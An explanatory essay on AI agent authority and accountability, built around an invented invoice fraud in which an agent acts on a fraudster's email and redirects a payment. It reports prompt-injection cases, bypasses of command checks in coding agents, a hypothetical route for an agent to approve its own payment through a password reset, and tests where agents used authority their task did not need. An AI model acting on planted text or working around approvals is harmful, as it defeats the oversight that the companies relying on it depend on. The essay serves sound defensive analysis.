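# Accountability for what an AI agent did: implicit and explicitly granted authority

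## What it means for an agent to have authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the software around it carries them out. Companies let such agents pay invoices, delete files and send messages. When an agent does damage, somebody has to establish what authority it had, where that authority came from and who is accountable for the result. Often nobody granted the authority deliberately, and it came from a setting, text the agent read, or permissions left over from earlier projects. Security researchers described the core of this problem in the 1980s, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

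### An invented case

Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent that handles bills from its suppliers. The agent reads a shared mailbox that anyone outside the company can email. It works in the accounting system through an account that two older scripts also use. That account lets it release payments under 50,000 euros without a second approval.

A fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails the company and asks it to make future payments to a new bank account. The agent changes the bank details in the supplier's record and then releases a payment of 48,200 euros, which goes to the fraudster. The accounting system logs each action, and the only name in either entry is that of the shared account.

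Nothing malfunctioned. The password was correct, the account had the right to edit supplier records, and the sum was under the limit. An investigator still has a good deal to find out:

- What could the agent do in the company's systems, beyond what it did that morning?
- How did it come to be able to do it?
- On whose instruction did it act?
- Which of the three programs that use the account made the change?
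- What had anyone actually granted to the agent?
- Could somebody have stopped it?
- Who answers for the 48,200 euros?

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from a similar incident, in which an agent sends an email disclosing information it should have kept private. They ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible, and they argue that in most deployed agent systems nobody can answer these questions with confidence. The question about policy assumes that one exists, but the manufacturer had no policy on whether its agent may change bank details, so its investigator needs the longer list.

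### Agents, credentials and tool calls

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. A tool is a function outside the model, such as "update supplier record". A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to another system to use the permissions attached to that credential.

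The model acts through tool calls. The software around it supplies a list of available tools, and the model produces a structured request that names one and fills in the values, for instance a supplier number and a new bank account. The software executes the request with the credential it holds and returns the result to the model as text, which may influence what the model does next. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, count reading data as a tool call, as well as writing it. The payment agent therefore made at least three calls: one to read the email, one to change the bank details and one to release the money.

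The accounting system authenticated the last two correctly. Authentication establishes who is making a request, here the holder of the shared account. Authorisation determines whether that party may take the requested action, which, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a valid token does not establish.

### Able, permitted, authorised

"The agent could change bank details" can mean three things. It can mean that the agent had the ability, because it had the tool and could produce a well-formed call. It can mean that the agent had permission, so the accounting system would accept the call. Or it can mean that the agent had authorisation, because someone entitled to decide had decided that it may do this.

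An agent can have the ability or authorisation to do something without having permission. Suppose an agent can request a payment of 60,000 euros, but the accounting system will hold it for a second approval. If the finance director has told the agent to pay that bill tonight, the payment is authorised in a sense but still lacks permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can construct a valid order to a broker but whose limits prohibit placing one. The same paper denies that a role prompt, text that tells the model what kind of assistant to be, establishes an enforceable limit by itself.

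The agent was able to change the bank details and had permission to do so, but nobody at the company had authorised the change. Bucci and Lu write in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that systems without explicit controls act up to the limit of what they can do. A human clerk with the same access might have hesitated and telephoned the supplier. Bucci and Lu observe that older governance arrangements relied on delegates who could interpret an ambiguity, ask, or decline.

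### Permission and effective authority

The company could not have learned everything it needed to know from a list of the agent's permissions, either, because permissions differ from authority. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses "permissions" for what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

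Their example has two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob can read it too. He then has authority over the file without having permission to read it. His authority depends both on the permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and on Alice's behaviour. If Alice stopped sending copies, Bob would lose his authority, even though every permission would stay the same.

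The fraudster was in Bob's position. He had no account with the manufacturer and appeared on no access list, but he could write to a mailbox, and the agent read and acted on the messages there. This gave him authority over the company's supplier records.

Writers use the word "authority" in conflicting ways. Bucci and Lu reserve it for the legitimate right to act, which is nearly the opposite of what the fraudster had. The term "effective authority" avoids this confusion. It means everything a principal can bring about, directly or through other programs, regardless of its listed permissions. A principal is a person, organisation or program that can be given authority and have actions attributed to it. A permission is a single right that a system enforces directly, such as the right to write to one table.

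Whether a control changes effective authority depends on which outcomes can still be reached. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bank. A case handler without access to payments cannot compensate a client. If the handler has direct access, one principal can do it alone. If a separate reviewer is required, compensation is still possible but takes two principals. The manufacturer uses both of these last two arrangements in one system, with a threshold of 50,000 euros. The fraudulent payment was 1,800 euros below the threshold, where one principal was enough.

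### Explicit grants and implicit authority

An explicit grant of authority is a decision by an identifiable principal, made before the act, to let another party do a stated thing within stated limits. If the head of purchasing had written in March that the agent may pay invoices that match an order, up to 50,000 euros each, to the bank account on file, that would have been an explicit grant. An investigator could then compare the agent's actions with the grant and immediately see that it did not cover the change of bank details.

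Implicit authority, which is different from the legal concept of "implied authority," is effective authority that no one explicitly granted. It arises in three ways.

Configuration is the plainest way to grant an agent authority. OpenCode, a coding assistant, has a Plan setting in which the main agent cannot use the ordinary file editor but can still edit files through the command line. Chen and colleagues checked 599 possible outcomes and found that the agent could bring about the same 537 in Plan as in the normal Build setting. A user who chose Plan to keep the agent from changing anything would have unknowingly granted it nearly all the authority that Build grants.

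Shared context is the text an agent works from, including instructions, documents, memory, tool results and messages. Its parts come from different people, and the agent may act on any of them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public code repository got an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The planted instruction let its author use permissions the agent already had. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the rule this attack broke in terms of roles. A retrieved document may supply facts, and a trusted directory may supply evidence of who the right recipient is, but supplying that information does not give either one the role of approving a disclosure.

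Permissions can also accumulate. The manufacturer's shared account can edit supplier records because one of the two scripts corrects postal addresses. When the company later connected the agent to the same account, the agent also gained the right to edit those records, including the bank details stored in them. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls this "implicit authority inheritance" and treats it as a violation of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its job requires. The problem gets worse over time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their state between tasks, describes permissions that silently broaden from one purpose to another and outlast the consent behind them. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority.

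### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The clearest example of how unplanned authority leads to damage is a much older one. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff later made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write there, they gave it "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own home directory. The billing information was in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

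A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for writing. The operating system found the compiler's licence and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, which was lost.

The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. Nobody had decided that it should; its licence was meant for writing to STAT and also covered BILL. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) simplifies this by giving the compiler access to BILL so that it can store billing information. The paper admits the simplification in a footnote and adds that the point is the same, which is true for the flaw it discusses. The original version is more useful for asking who granted what, because the compiler's right to write to BILL was a by-product of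 a decision about a different file.

Hardy considers several fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse all file names in SYSX, but some users may legitimately want output there. It could refuse BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

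Tymshare tried to patch the problem with a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. But some applications soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a single reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user without rights to BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

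### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The accident was possible because of what Miller, Yee and Shapiro call ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone allowed through. On Unix systems, for example, a program opens a file by supplying its name, and the system checks whether the account the program runs under has permission.

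Miller and Shapiro use two Unix commands to show that a program need not run with all of its user's authority. To copy a file with `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user passes two names, and `cp` must be able to open any file the user might have named. It therefore runs with all of the user's authority over the file system. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` the result is the same, but the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` needs no other access to do its work, although on ordinary systems it has that access anyway.

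The payment agent is in the same position as `cp`. It sends a supplier number and new bank details, and the call runs with all the rights of the shared account. The call does not identify the grant it relies on. If the agent had been required to name one, it could have named only the right to correct addresses, and the mismatch with a change of bank details would have been visible.

A confused deputy is a program that can be misled by someone who lacks its authority into using that authority on their behalf. Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority makes this confusion avoidable, but it doesn't guarantee that a program will avoid it. A program that tries every permission it holds until one works is as easy to mislead as one that can't choose which permission to use.

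Language models make the old problem harder because an agent receives the company's instructions and the stranger's email as one body of text. Hardy's compiler at least received the user's file name separately from the name of the statistics file, which was built into the program. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent needs authority to read an inbox, but the inbox is also a source of hostile instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

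The analogy with the compiler has a limit. A genuine supplier, like the fraudster, has no rights in the manufacturer's accounting system, yet the manufacturer wants a genuine change of bank details to go through. Someone inside has to use their own authority at the supplier's request, after checking that the request is real. A rule that requesters must bring their own authority would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but here it would block the honest supplier along with the fraudster. The company has to decide whose requests to accept for each kind of change, and what to check before acting on them.

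### Accountability, auditability, auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the system's ability to produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence to do this, and they break it down into five conditions. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence.

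The manufacturer can begin auditing tomorrow by interviewing staff, reading the email and comparing timestamps. Its difficulty is auditability, because three programs share one name in the log and the system never recorded which of them took each action. A more careful audit can't recover that information from the log. Other evidence, such as the scripts' own schedules, may fill the gap, but the company can't count on having it.

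Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which follows almost directly from their definitions. A company can still assign responsibility by ruling that the finance director answers for every payment, whatever the log contains. This rule is workable, but it doesn't settle whether the agent went beyond what anyone had granted, or therefore what the company ought to change.

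### Why so much authority is implicit

Not all of this is carelessness. Reusing an account that already works is quick, while setting up a new one with exactly the right permissions takes time, and the new account tends to fail the first time the agent has to process an unusual invoice. Bucci and Lu list the ordinary reasons for broad grants: precise limits are inconvenient to define, systems request more access than they need as a precaution, and whoever asks for access has little incentive to ask for less.

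Even with more effort, people could not always specify in advance exactly what authority an agent needs, because they give it a goal and it works out the steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang stress that the plan is often incomplete when the task is delegated, since the agent may discover which resource it needs only after looking at an intermediate result. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository requires two read-only tools. But the next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository.

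When an agent has narrow permissions and must request approval for each extension, people stop reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of them. It is unclear from that figure alone whether the requests were sensible or the users inattentive, but it gives little reason to rely on approval prompts as a safeguard.

The strength of these excuses depends on the agent's job. They are strong for a general-purpose coding assistant, because nobody knows its next task. They are weaker for an accounts-payable agent, which does much the same thing every day. It reads an invoice, matches it with an order and pays the bank account on file. The manufacturer could have foreseen that changing the bank account on file is a different kind of act, and it could have given the agent its own user account without permission to do it.

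## Working out what the agent was able to do

The manufacturer's investigator knows that the agent changed a supplier's bank details and released a payment. She can't learn from the log what else it could have done that morning, because programs rarely use more than a fraction of their access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. She also needs to know the agent's unused permissions to work out which other records to check for damage, and whether anyone else would have had to cooperate in the fraud.

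### Taking stock of the configuration

She has to pick a moment, shortly before the fraudulent change, and collect the settings as they stood then. Staff tend to change passwords and remove rights as soon as they discover a fraud, so today's settings may describe a different system. The inventory covers five things:

- Credentials: all those within the agent's reach, including any stored in files or in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts.
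- Roles: the permissions each credential carries in each system, along with any limits, such as the 50,000 euros above which a payment needs approval.
- Tools: everything the model can call, and how much each tool leaves open. A tool that runs any command typed into it counts for more than a dozen narrow ones.
- Modes: settings that turn approvals on or off, or confine the agent to part of a machine.
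- Reachable programs: whatever the agent can start, instruct or supply with data, including other agents.

People most easily forget the programs that the agent could reach. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few rights. The agent can trigger the company's build pipeline, which tests and installs new software and holds the credentials for the live systems. If the agent can also write the scripts that the pipeline runs, the sandbox does little to limit what it can do.

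The payment agent can access the mailbox and the shared account, and it has a few tools and no special modes. Two scripts also use the shared account, and the investigator should check whether the agent can edit or start either of them.

### Outcomes and routes

The next step is to list the outcomes that matter, described as results and not as tool calls. For example, the list would include "this supplier's money goes to a different bank account", since "the agent calls the update function" is only one way to produce that result. Chen and colleagues start from such a list in their AuthorityLens framework. For each outcome, they write a small contract that specifies the starting conditions and what counts as completion. Replacing a password, for instance, requires both activating the new one and retiring the old one.

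For each outcome, the investigator then looks for every route to it and notes who has to take part in each one. One working route proves that the outcome was possible. Showing that it was impossible is much harder, because she has to rule out every route.

Overlooked routes to an action often run through maintenance. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that the analysis must include the power to update a system, recover an account, override a rule or switch off a control. They applied their method to a protocol from Havenlon, the security company they work for. The ordinary route to a protected action needed the cooperation of five trust domains (sets of components under common control), while a route that began by replacing a certificate needed three. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it does not establish whether a deployed system has even shorter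 routes.

Suppose the manufacturer's accounting system emails password-reset links for the second approver to the shared mailbox. An agent with a web browser among its tools could request a reset, open the link and approve its own payment of 60,000 euros, even though its list of permissions would not include approval.

### What a permission list leaves out

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, describes two things that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss. One is gatekeeping, where an agent has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for someone else. The other is composition, where an agent's reach depends on what other agents can do and whether it can influence them.

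To find cases of composition, Parisel draws a graph of agents. Two agents can be linked if one writes to a place that the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. He treats message channels as two-way even when they look one-way, because an agent that receives a task sends back a result, which may contain instructions. The graph keeps only links whose potential reach exceeds a threshold chosen by the company. The method is deliberately pessimistic, and Parisel says a link is not evidence that one agent ever commanded another. It is a reason to look more closely.

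Goel ran a small test of whether spare authority does harm when the agent has no reason to use it. He gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 tools for reading files, writing files, running commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. He then ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with it.

In one scenario, the task required only reading and writing files, but the agent ran commands in four of the ten unprotected runs. In another, passwords were stored in environment variables, and the agent exposed them in every run. In a third, pipeline scripts leaked secrets in all ten runs. Removing the command tool, clearing the environment variables and checking the scripts against a policy each reduced unsafe runs to zero in the corresponding scenario. Filtering planted instructions out of the files the agent read only reduced unsafe runs from nine in ten to five in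 ten.

Goel designed these scenarios to elicit the problems, and they involve one model that is no longer current, so the percentages don't measure how often such things happen in companies. The scenarios do show that an agent may use authority its task doesn't require, even without an attacker.

### Can a right ever leak?

The investigator might want assurance that no sequence of permitted steps could have given the agent a particular right, such as the right to approve payments. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no single method can decide this for every system.

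An access matrix describes who has which rights in a system. It has a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects can have columns too. Each cell contains the rights that the subject has over the object. If Sam owns a file called Data and lets Joe read it, Sam's cell for that file contains "own" and Joe's contains "read".

Commands change the matrix. A command may first test whether certain rights are present. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of simple operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. A typical command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. The commands can run in any order, which suits an AI agent because nobody knows in advance what it will do.

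A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that didn't contain it. A starting configuration is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. By this definition almost every useful system is unsafe, since owners share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. The manufacturer would remove its system administrator, who can give anyone approval rights, and check whether the agent could still obtain them.

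The proof uses Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues show that an access matrix can simulate any such machine. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, the symbol in it becomes a right the subject has over itself, and ownership links each subject to the next. They write the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A method that could always predict leaks could then predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no method can do that.

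The question is decidable for some restricted systems. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can always find the answer, but it probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the system. An algorithm also exists for systems in which every command performs a single operation, though Harrison and colleagues call these systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the original proof of how hard the single-operation case is.

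An investigator may still be able to settle the question for one particular system. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to one in programming languages, where no method can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can still write a particular grammar and prove that it isn't. The theorem rules out a tool that can certify every system, and an auditor should distrust a product that claims to do so.

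It also suggests checking early whether the agent, or any program it can reach, can grant rights or create accounts. If none of them can, the matrix stays fixed and the investigator has a finite set of permissions to work through. If the agent can administer accounts, she has to consider all the matrices it could produce. Removing that power from an agent makes the next investigation far easier.

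### The take-grant model

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed that the question becomes easy if the rules for passing on rights are simple enough. The result was the take-grant model, which draws a system as a graph. Its points are active subjects and passive objects, and an arrow from one point to another carries a label with the rights that the first has over the second. Two of these rights govern the spread of all the others:

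- If Ann has the "take" right over Ben, she can take any right that Ben has.
- If Ann has the "grant" right over Ben, she can give him any right that she has.

Subjects can also create new points and give up rights of their own.

Under these rules, Ben can get rights from Ann even if only Ann can take from him, provided they cooperate. Ben creates a new object, say a folder, over which he has both take and grant rights. Ann takes the grant right over the folder from Ben and uses it to give the folder one of her own rights. Ben then takes that right from the folder. Bishop concludes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that the direction of the arrow between cooperating subjects makes no difference. If a group of subjects is connected by take or grant arrows, any right one member holds is available to every other member.

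Checking whether a subject could acquire a given right takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects may create any number of new objects, which the general model can't handle. A similar test determines whether a subject could steal a right, meaning obtain it without any original holder giving it away. If theft was possible, the design was at fault. Otherwise, some holder of the right must have passed it on, and an investigator can ask which one did.

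Information can move even when rights don't, as when Alice sent Bob copies of the password file. In *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, Bishop and Snyder (1979) add dashed arrows to the graph for such transfers and show that a computer can find them just as quickly. They also find that information can't pass directly between two passive objects, because a subject has to carry it.

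In the manufacturer's graph, the fraudster can write to the mailbox and the agent can read it, so a dashed arrow connects them. The model shows that the fraudster's text could reach the agent, but it can't represent the possibility that the agent would obey it. Its rules also can't express a condition such as "only up to 50,000 euros". *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, found that the model could be used to identify flaws in an existing system, but only with extensions. An auditor can use the graph to find the connections, but then has to examine by hand what can happen along each one.

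### Measuring authority by coalitions

The manufacturer also wants to know how many parties must act together for something to happen, which AuthorityLens measures. Chen and colleagues call a group of principals sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let its members bring it about without anyone else. The group is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient. In the earlier bank example, the case handler and the separate reviewer form such a coalition.

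One configuration can pass through many states, for instance as agents start and stop helper agents. Chen and colleagues find the minimal coalitions in each possible state and pool them. They then calculate three measures for a fixed list of outcomes they call a portfolio.

System Authority, written *v*, is the share of the portfolio that the system can bring about at all:

*v* = possible outcomes ÷ all outcomes in the portfolio

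Authority Separation, written *m̄*, is the average number of principals needed. For each possible outcome *x*, *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest coalition that can bring it about:

*m̄* = sum of *m*(*x*) over the possible outcomes ÷ number of possible outcomes

Principal Authority, written *a*(*p*), is a score for a single principal *p*. Here *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for *x* that includes *p*:

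*a*(*p*) = sum of 1 ÷ *d*(*p*, *x*) over all outcomes ÷ number of outcomes in the portfolio

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if it needs one partner and ⅓ if it needs two. It scores 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition for that outcome. Principals' scores needn't add up to 1. If two agents can each delete a file alone, both score 1 for deleting it, because neither one's power reduces the other's.

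### Three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to 13 configurations of OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Their portfolio of 599 outcomes ranges from reading a private file to granting access and installing software. They read the source code of fixed versions of each product to find possible routes, then used controlled test environments to check that operations achieved the outcomes. Where a route needed approval, they supplied it themselves, because they wanted to know what could happen if every approval was given.

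The table shows the number of outcomes grouped by how many principals each one needs. "Review" is an optional feature of Gemini CLI in which a second language model checks the agent's actions. The last column is the main agent's own score.

| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Impossible | *v* | *m̄* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask; Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
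| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build; OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default, review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 | 0.364 |
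| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo, review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 | 0.121 |
| Gemini Plan, review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 | 0.071 |

Switching Codex from Ask mode to Full Access adds only two possible outcomes, going from 597 to 599, but the agent no longer needs anyone's approval. In Ask mode it can bring about 53% of the outcomes alone and needs the user for nearly all the rest. With Full Access it can bring about all of them alone. An investigator who asked only what the system could do would see almost no difference between the two modes.

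OpenCode and Gemini both have a Plan mode, but the two modes restrict the agent differently. OpenCode's leaves the command line available, so every outcome possible in Build mode is still possible. Gemini's removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. The investigator therefore can't rely on a mode's name or description and has to find out which ways of acting it blocks.

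Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. OpenCode's main agent can hand work to Explore, a helper that looks through code, and Explore can bring about all 537 outcomes by itself. Chen and colleagues call this replication, because it gives another agent the same authority, whereas separation makes a second party necessary. In Codex's Auto mode, the approver is a language model called Guardian, which can bring about 134 outcomes without the main agent, most of them by reading data.

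Checking individual commands can also protect less than limiting what the program can reach. Chen and colleagues found ways around the command checks in both Codex and OpenCode. In Codex, a sandbox still protected files outside the working folder, so the agent still needed an approver to delete them. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so the agent could delete such files without approval. Chen and colleagues reported the findings privately to both developers in September 2026 and don't claim that either has confirmed them.

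The results depend on which outcomes are in the portfolio, and all 599 count equally, whether harmless or disastrous. The measures also describe what is possible, not how often it happens. Missing a route would make a system look safer than it is, because the true *v* could be higher than reported and an outcome could need fewer principals than the table shows. These caveats matter most for the averages. The difference between Gemini's two kinds of mode, 552 outcomes against 76, is too large to depend much on a few missed routes.

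### Five outcomes at the manufacturer

The manufacturer needs only five outcomes, not 599, to cover most of what the payment agent could do. The table shows how many principals each outcome requires under the present rules and under two stricter designs.

| Outcome | Present rules | Approval for bank changes and all payments | Approval for bank changes and large payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | 1 | 1 | 1 |
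| Post entries in the accounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Make a payment under 50,000 euros | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Make a larger payment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average number of principals | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| The agent's score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Under the present rules, the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 5, or 1.2. The agent scores 1 for each of the first four outcomes and ½ for the last, so its score is 4.5 ÷ 5, or 0.9. Requiring a second person for bank changes and every payment raises the average to 1.6 and lowers the agent's score to 0.7. The system can still produce all five outcomes, so *v* remains 1.

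The scores don't measure what went wrong, even though they would favour that strict design. The harmful outcome was money going to a bank account that nobody had checked, which required both a change of bank details and a payment. The agent could do both alone. Under either of the stricter designs, a second person would have had to approve the change of bank details, and the last design requires this without making somebody approve every small invoice. Approving all payments would offer another chance to notice the fraud, but only if the approver compared the account number with something other than the altered record.

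The wording of an outcome matters just as much. "Make a single payment of 60,000 euros" requires two principals. But if the accounting system checks each payment separately, the agent can send 30,000 euros twice, so "send a supplier 60,000 euros" requires only one principal. An investigator who copied the outcome from the company's approval rule would miss that the payment could be split.

### When a second person counts

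Accountants and security engineers call this arrangement separation of duty, meaning that a sensitive task must involve at least two parties. Chen and colleagues trace its use in computer security to work by David Clark and David Wilson in 1987. Later researchers found that fixed permissions may not be enough to enforce it, because whether an action is allowed can depend on who did what earlier. For example, the manufacturer could let the agent change bank details and make payments but forbid it to pay a supplier whose details it had changed. A fixed list of permissions can't express that rule, because it depends on the history of the particular supplier.

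Two principals may not be independent. AuthorityLens counts every required approver as a separate principal, even one who is careless or easily misled. Wu and colleagues are stricter and treat components under common control as one party. They also don't count a second component as a separate check if the first can change its rules, supply everything it bases its decision on, switch it off or bypass it. By that standard, the two approvers would count as one because of the password-reset link in the shared mailbox.

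Suppose the manufacturer does require a second person to approve bank changes, and the agent prepares the request. The approver sees the supplier's name, the new account number and a sentence explaining that the supplier has changed banks. The agent took all three from the fraudster's email. To check the request, the approver needs information that the agent doesn't control, such as a telephone number for the supplier. The number in the supplier record may not be reliable, because the agent's account can edit that field too.

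## Tracing how permissions accumulated

The investigator now knows what the agent could do on the morning of the fraud, but she still has to find out how it got the permissions to do it. For each permission, she looks for who added it, when, and for what job.

The accounting system's change log may show the date and login for each change, but it seldom gives the reason. She looks for the reasons in helpdesk tickets, project plans, release notes and people's memories. If the system stores only its current settings, old backups are the next best source. She then applies the changes in order and compares the result with her inventory. Any permission that no recorded change explains is worth checking, because someone may have added it in a way that leaves no record.

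### From three permissions to eleven

The manufacturer's agent started with three permissions and had eleven after nine months. The last column shows how many of them the agent used in the 90 days before the fraud.

| Month | Permissions added | Reason | Running total | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Read the mailbox; read orders; post invoices for a clerk to pay | The agent's job | 3 | 3 |
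| 4 | Create, edit, merge and export supplier records | Data migration | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | Release payments under 50,000 euros | Approvals took too long | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | Issue credit notes; change payment terms | Software update | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | Read bank statements | Auditors' visit | 11 | 0 |

In month 4 the company wanted the agent to help copy bank details from old supplier files into the accounting system. The agent still used a limited access key from its trial, which couldn't write to supplier records, so a technician gave the agent the password to the shared account, which the address script already used to edit those records. The migration took two weeks, and nobody revoked the agent's access to the account afterwards.

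Until month 6, a clerk had to release each payment the agent prepared. She approved nearly all of them, and in month 6 her manager ticked a box that let the shared account release payments under 50,000 euros by itself. Between months 4 and 6, the agent could have redirected a supplier's money only if the clerk had released the payment. After month 6, it could have redirected payments under 50,000 euros without anyone's approval.

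Seven of the eleven permissions (64%) were idle, including the one that let the agent change bank details. To establish this, the investigator has to end her 90-day window just before the fraud, because otherwise the fraudulent change would count as use and make the permission look necessary. She also has to exclude the address script's weekly edits under the same account name.

### How the additions happen

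Temporary jobs are the most familiar cause of accumulated permissions. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "privilege creep" to mean a permission that remains available after the last step that needed it. They separately count permissions that the work never needed, because these call for a different remedy. An end date would have removed the agent's right to edit supplier records, but it would not have addressed the agent's right to issue credit notes, which it never had any reason to do.

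The credit notes came from new tools on an existing connection. The maker of the accounting software added two functions in an update, and the agent's software made them available to the model along with the old ones, without anyone at the manufacturer deciding that it should. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) from the American standards institute NIST, lists as an open question whether authorisation policies can adapt when an agent gains new tools. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that even when the list of tools stays the same, the remote service behind a tool can change.

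Companies also copy roles. Copying an old account's permissions to a new one takes a minute, and the new account gets everything the old one has accumulated. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that companies manage more than 80% of access to their online business applications through fixed profiles, bundles of permissions that tend to grow and that few people trim. An agent given an existing account also inherits its accumulated permissions. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 43% of organisations ran agents on shared service accounts and 31% let them work under an employee's identity.

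### Standing approvals

Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation that either permits a sensitive operation or expands the agent's grant. An "always allow" button turns permission for one operation into an expansion of the grant. The user sees a single command, but the approval covers every later command of that kind, even in a different project months later.

The best data on how people use such buttons come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which looked at users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this to mean that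 they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent on one's own screen, but it doesn't work for an accounts-payable agent that works through a mailbox with nobody watching.

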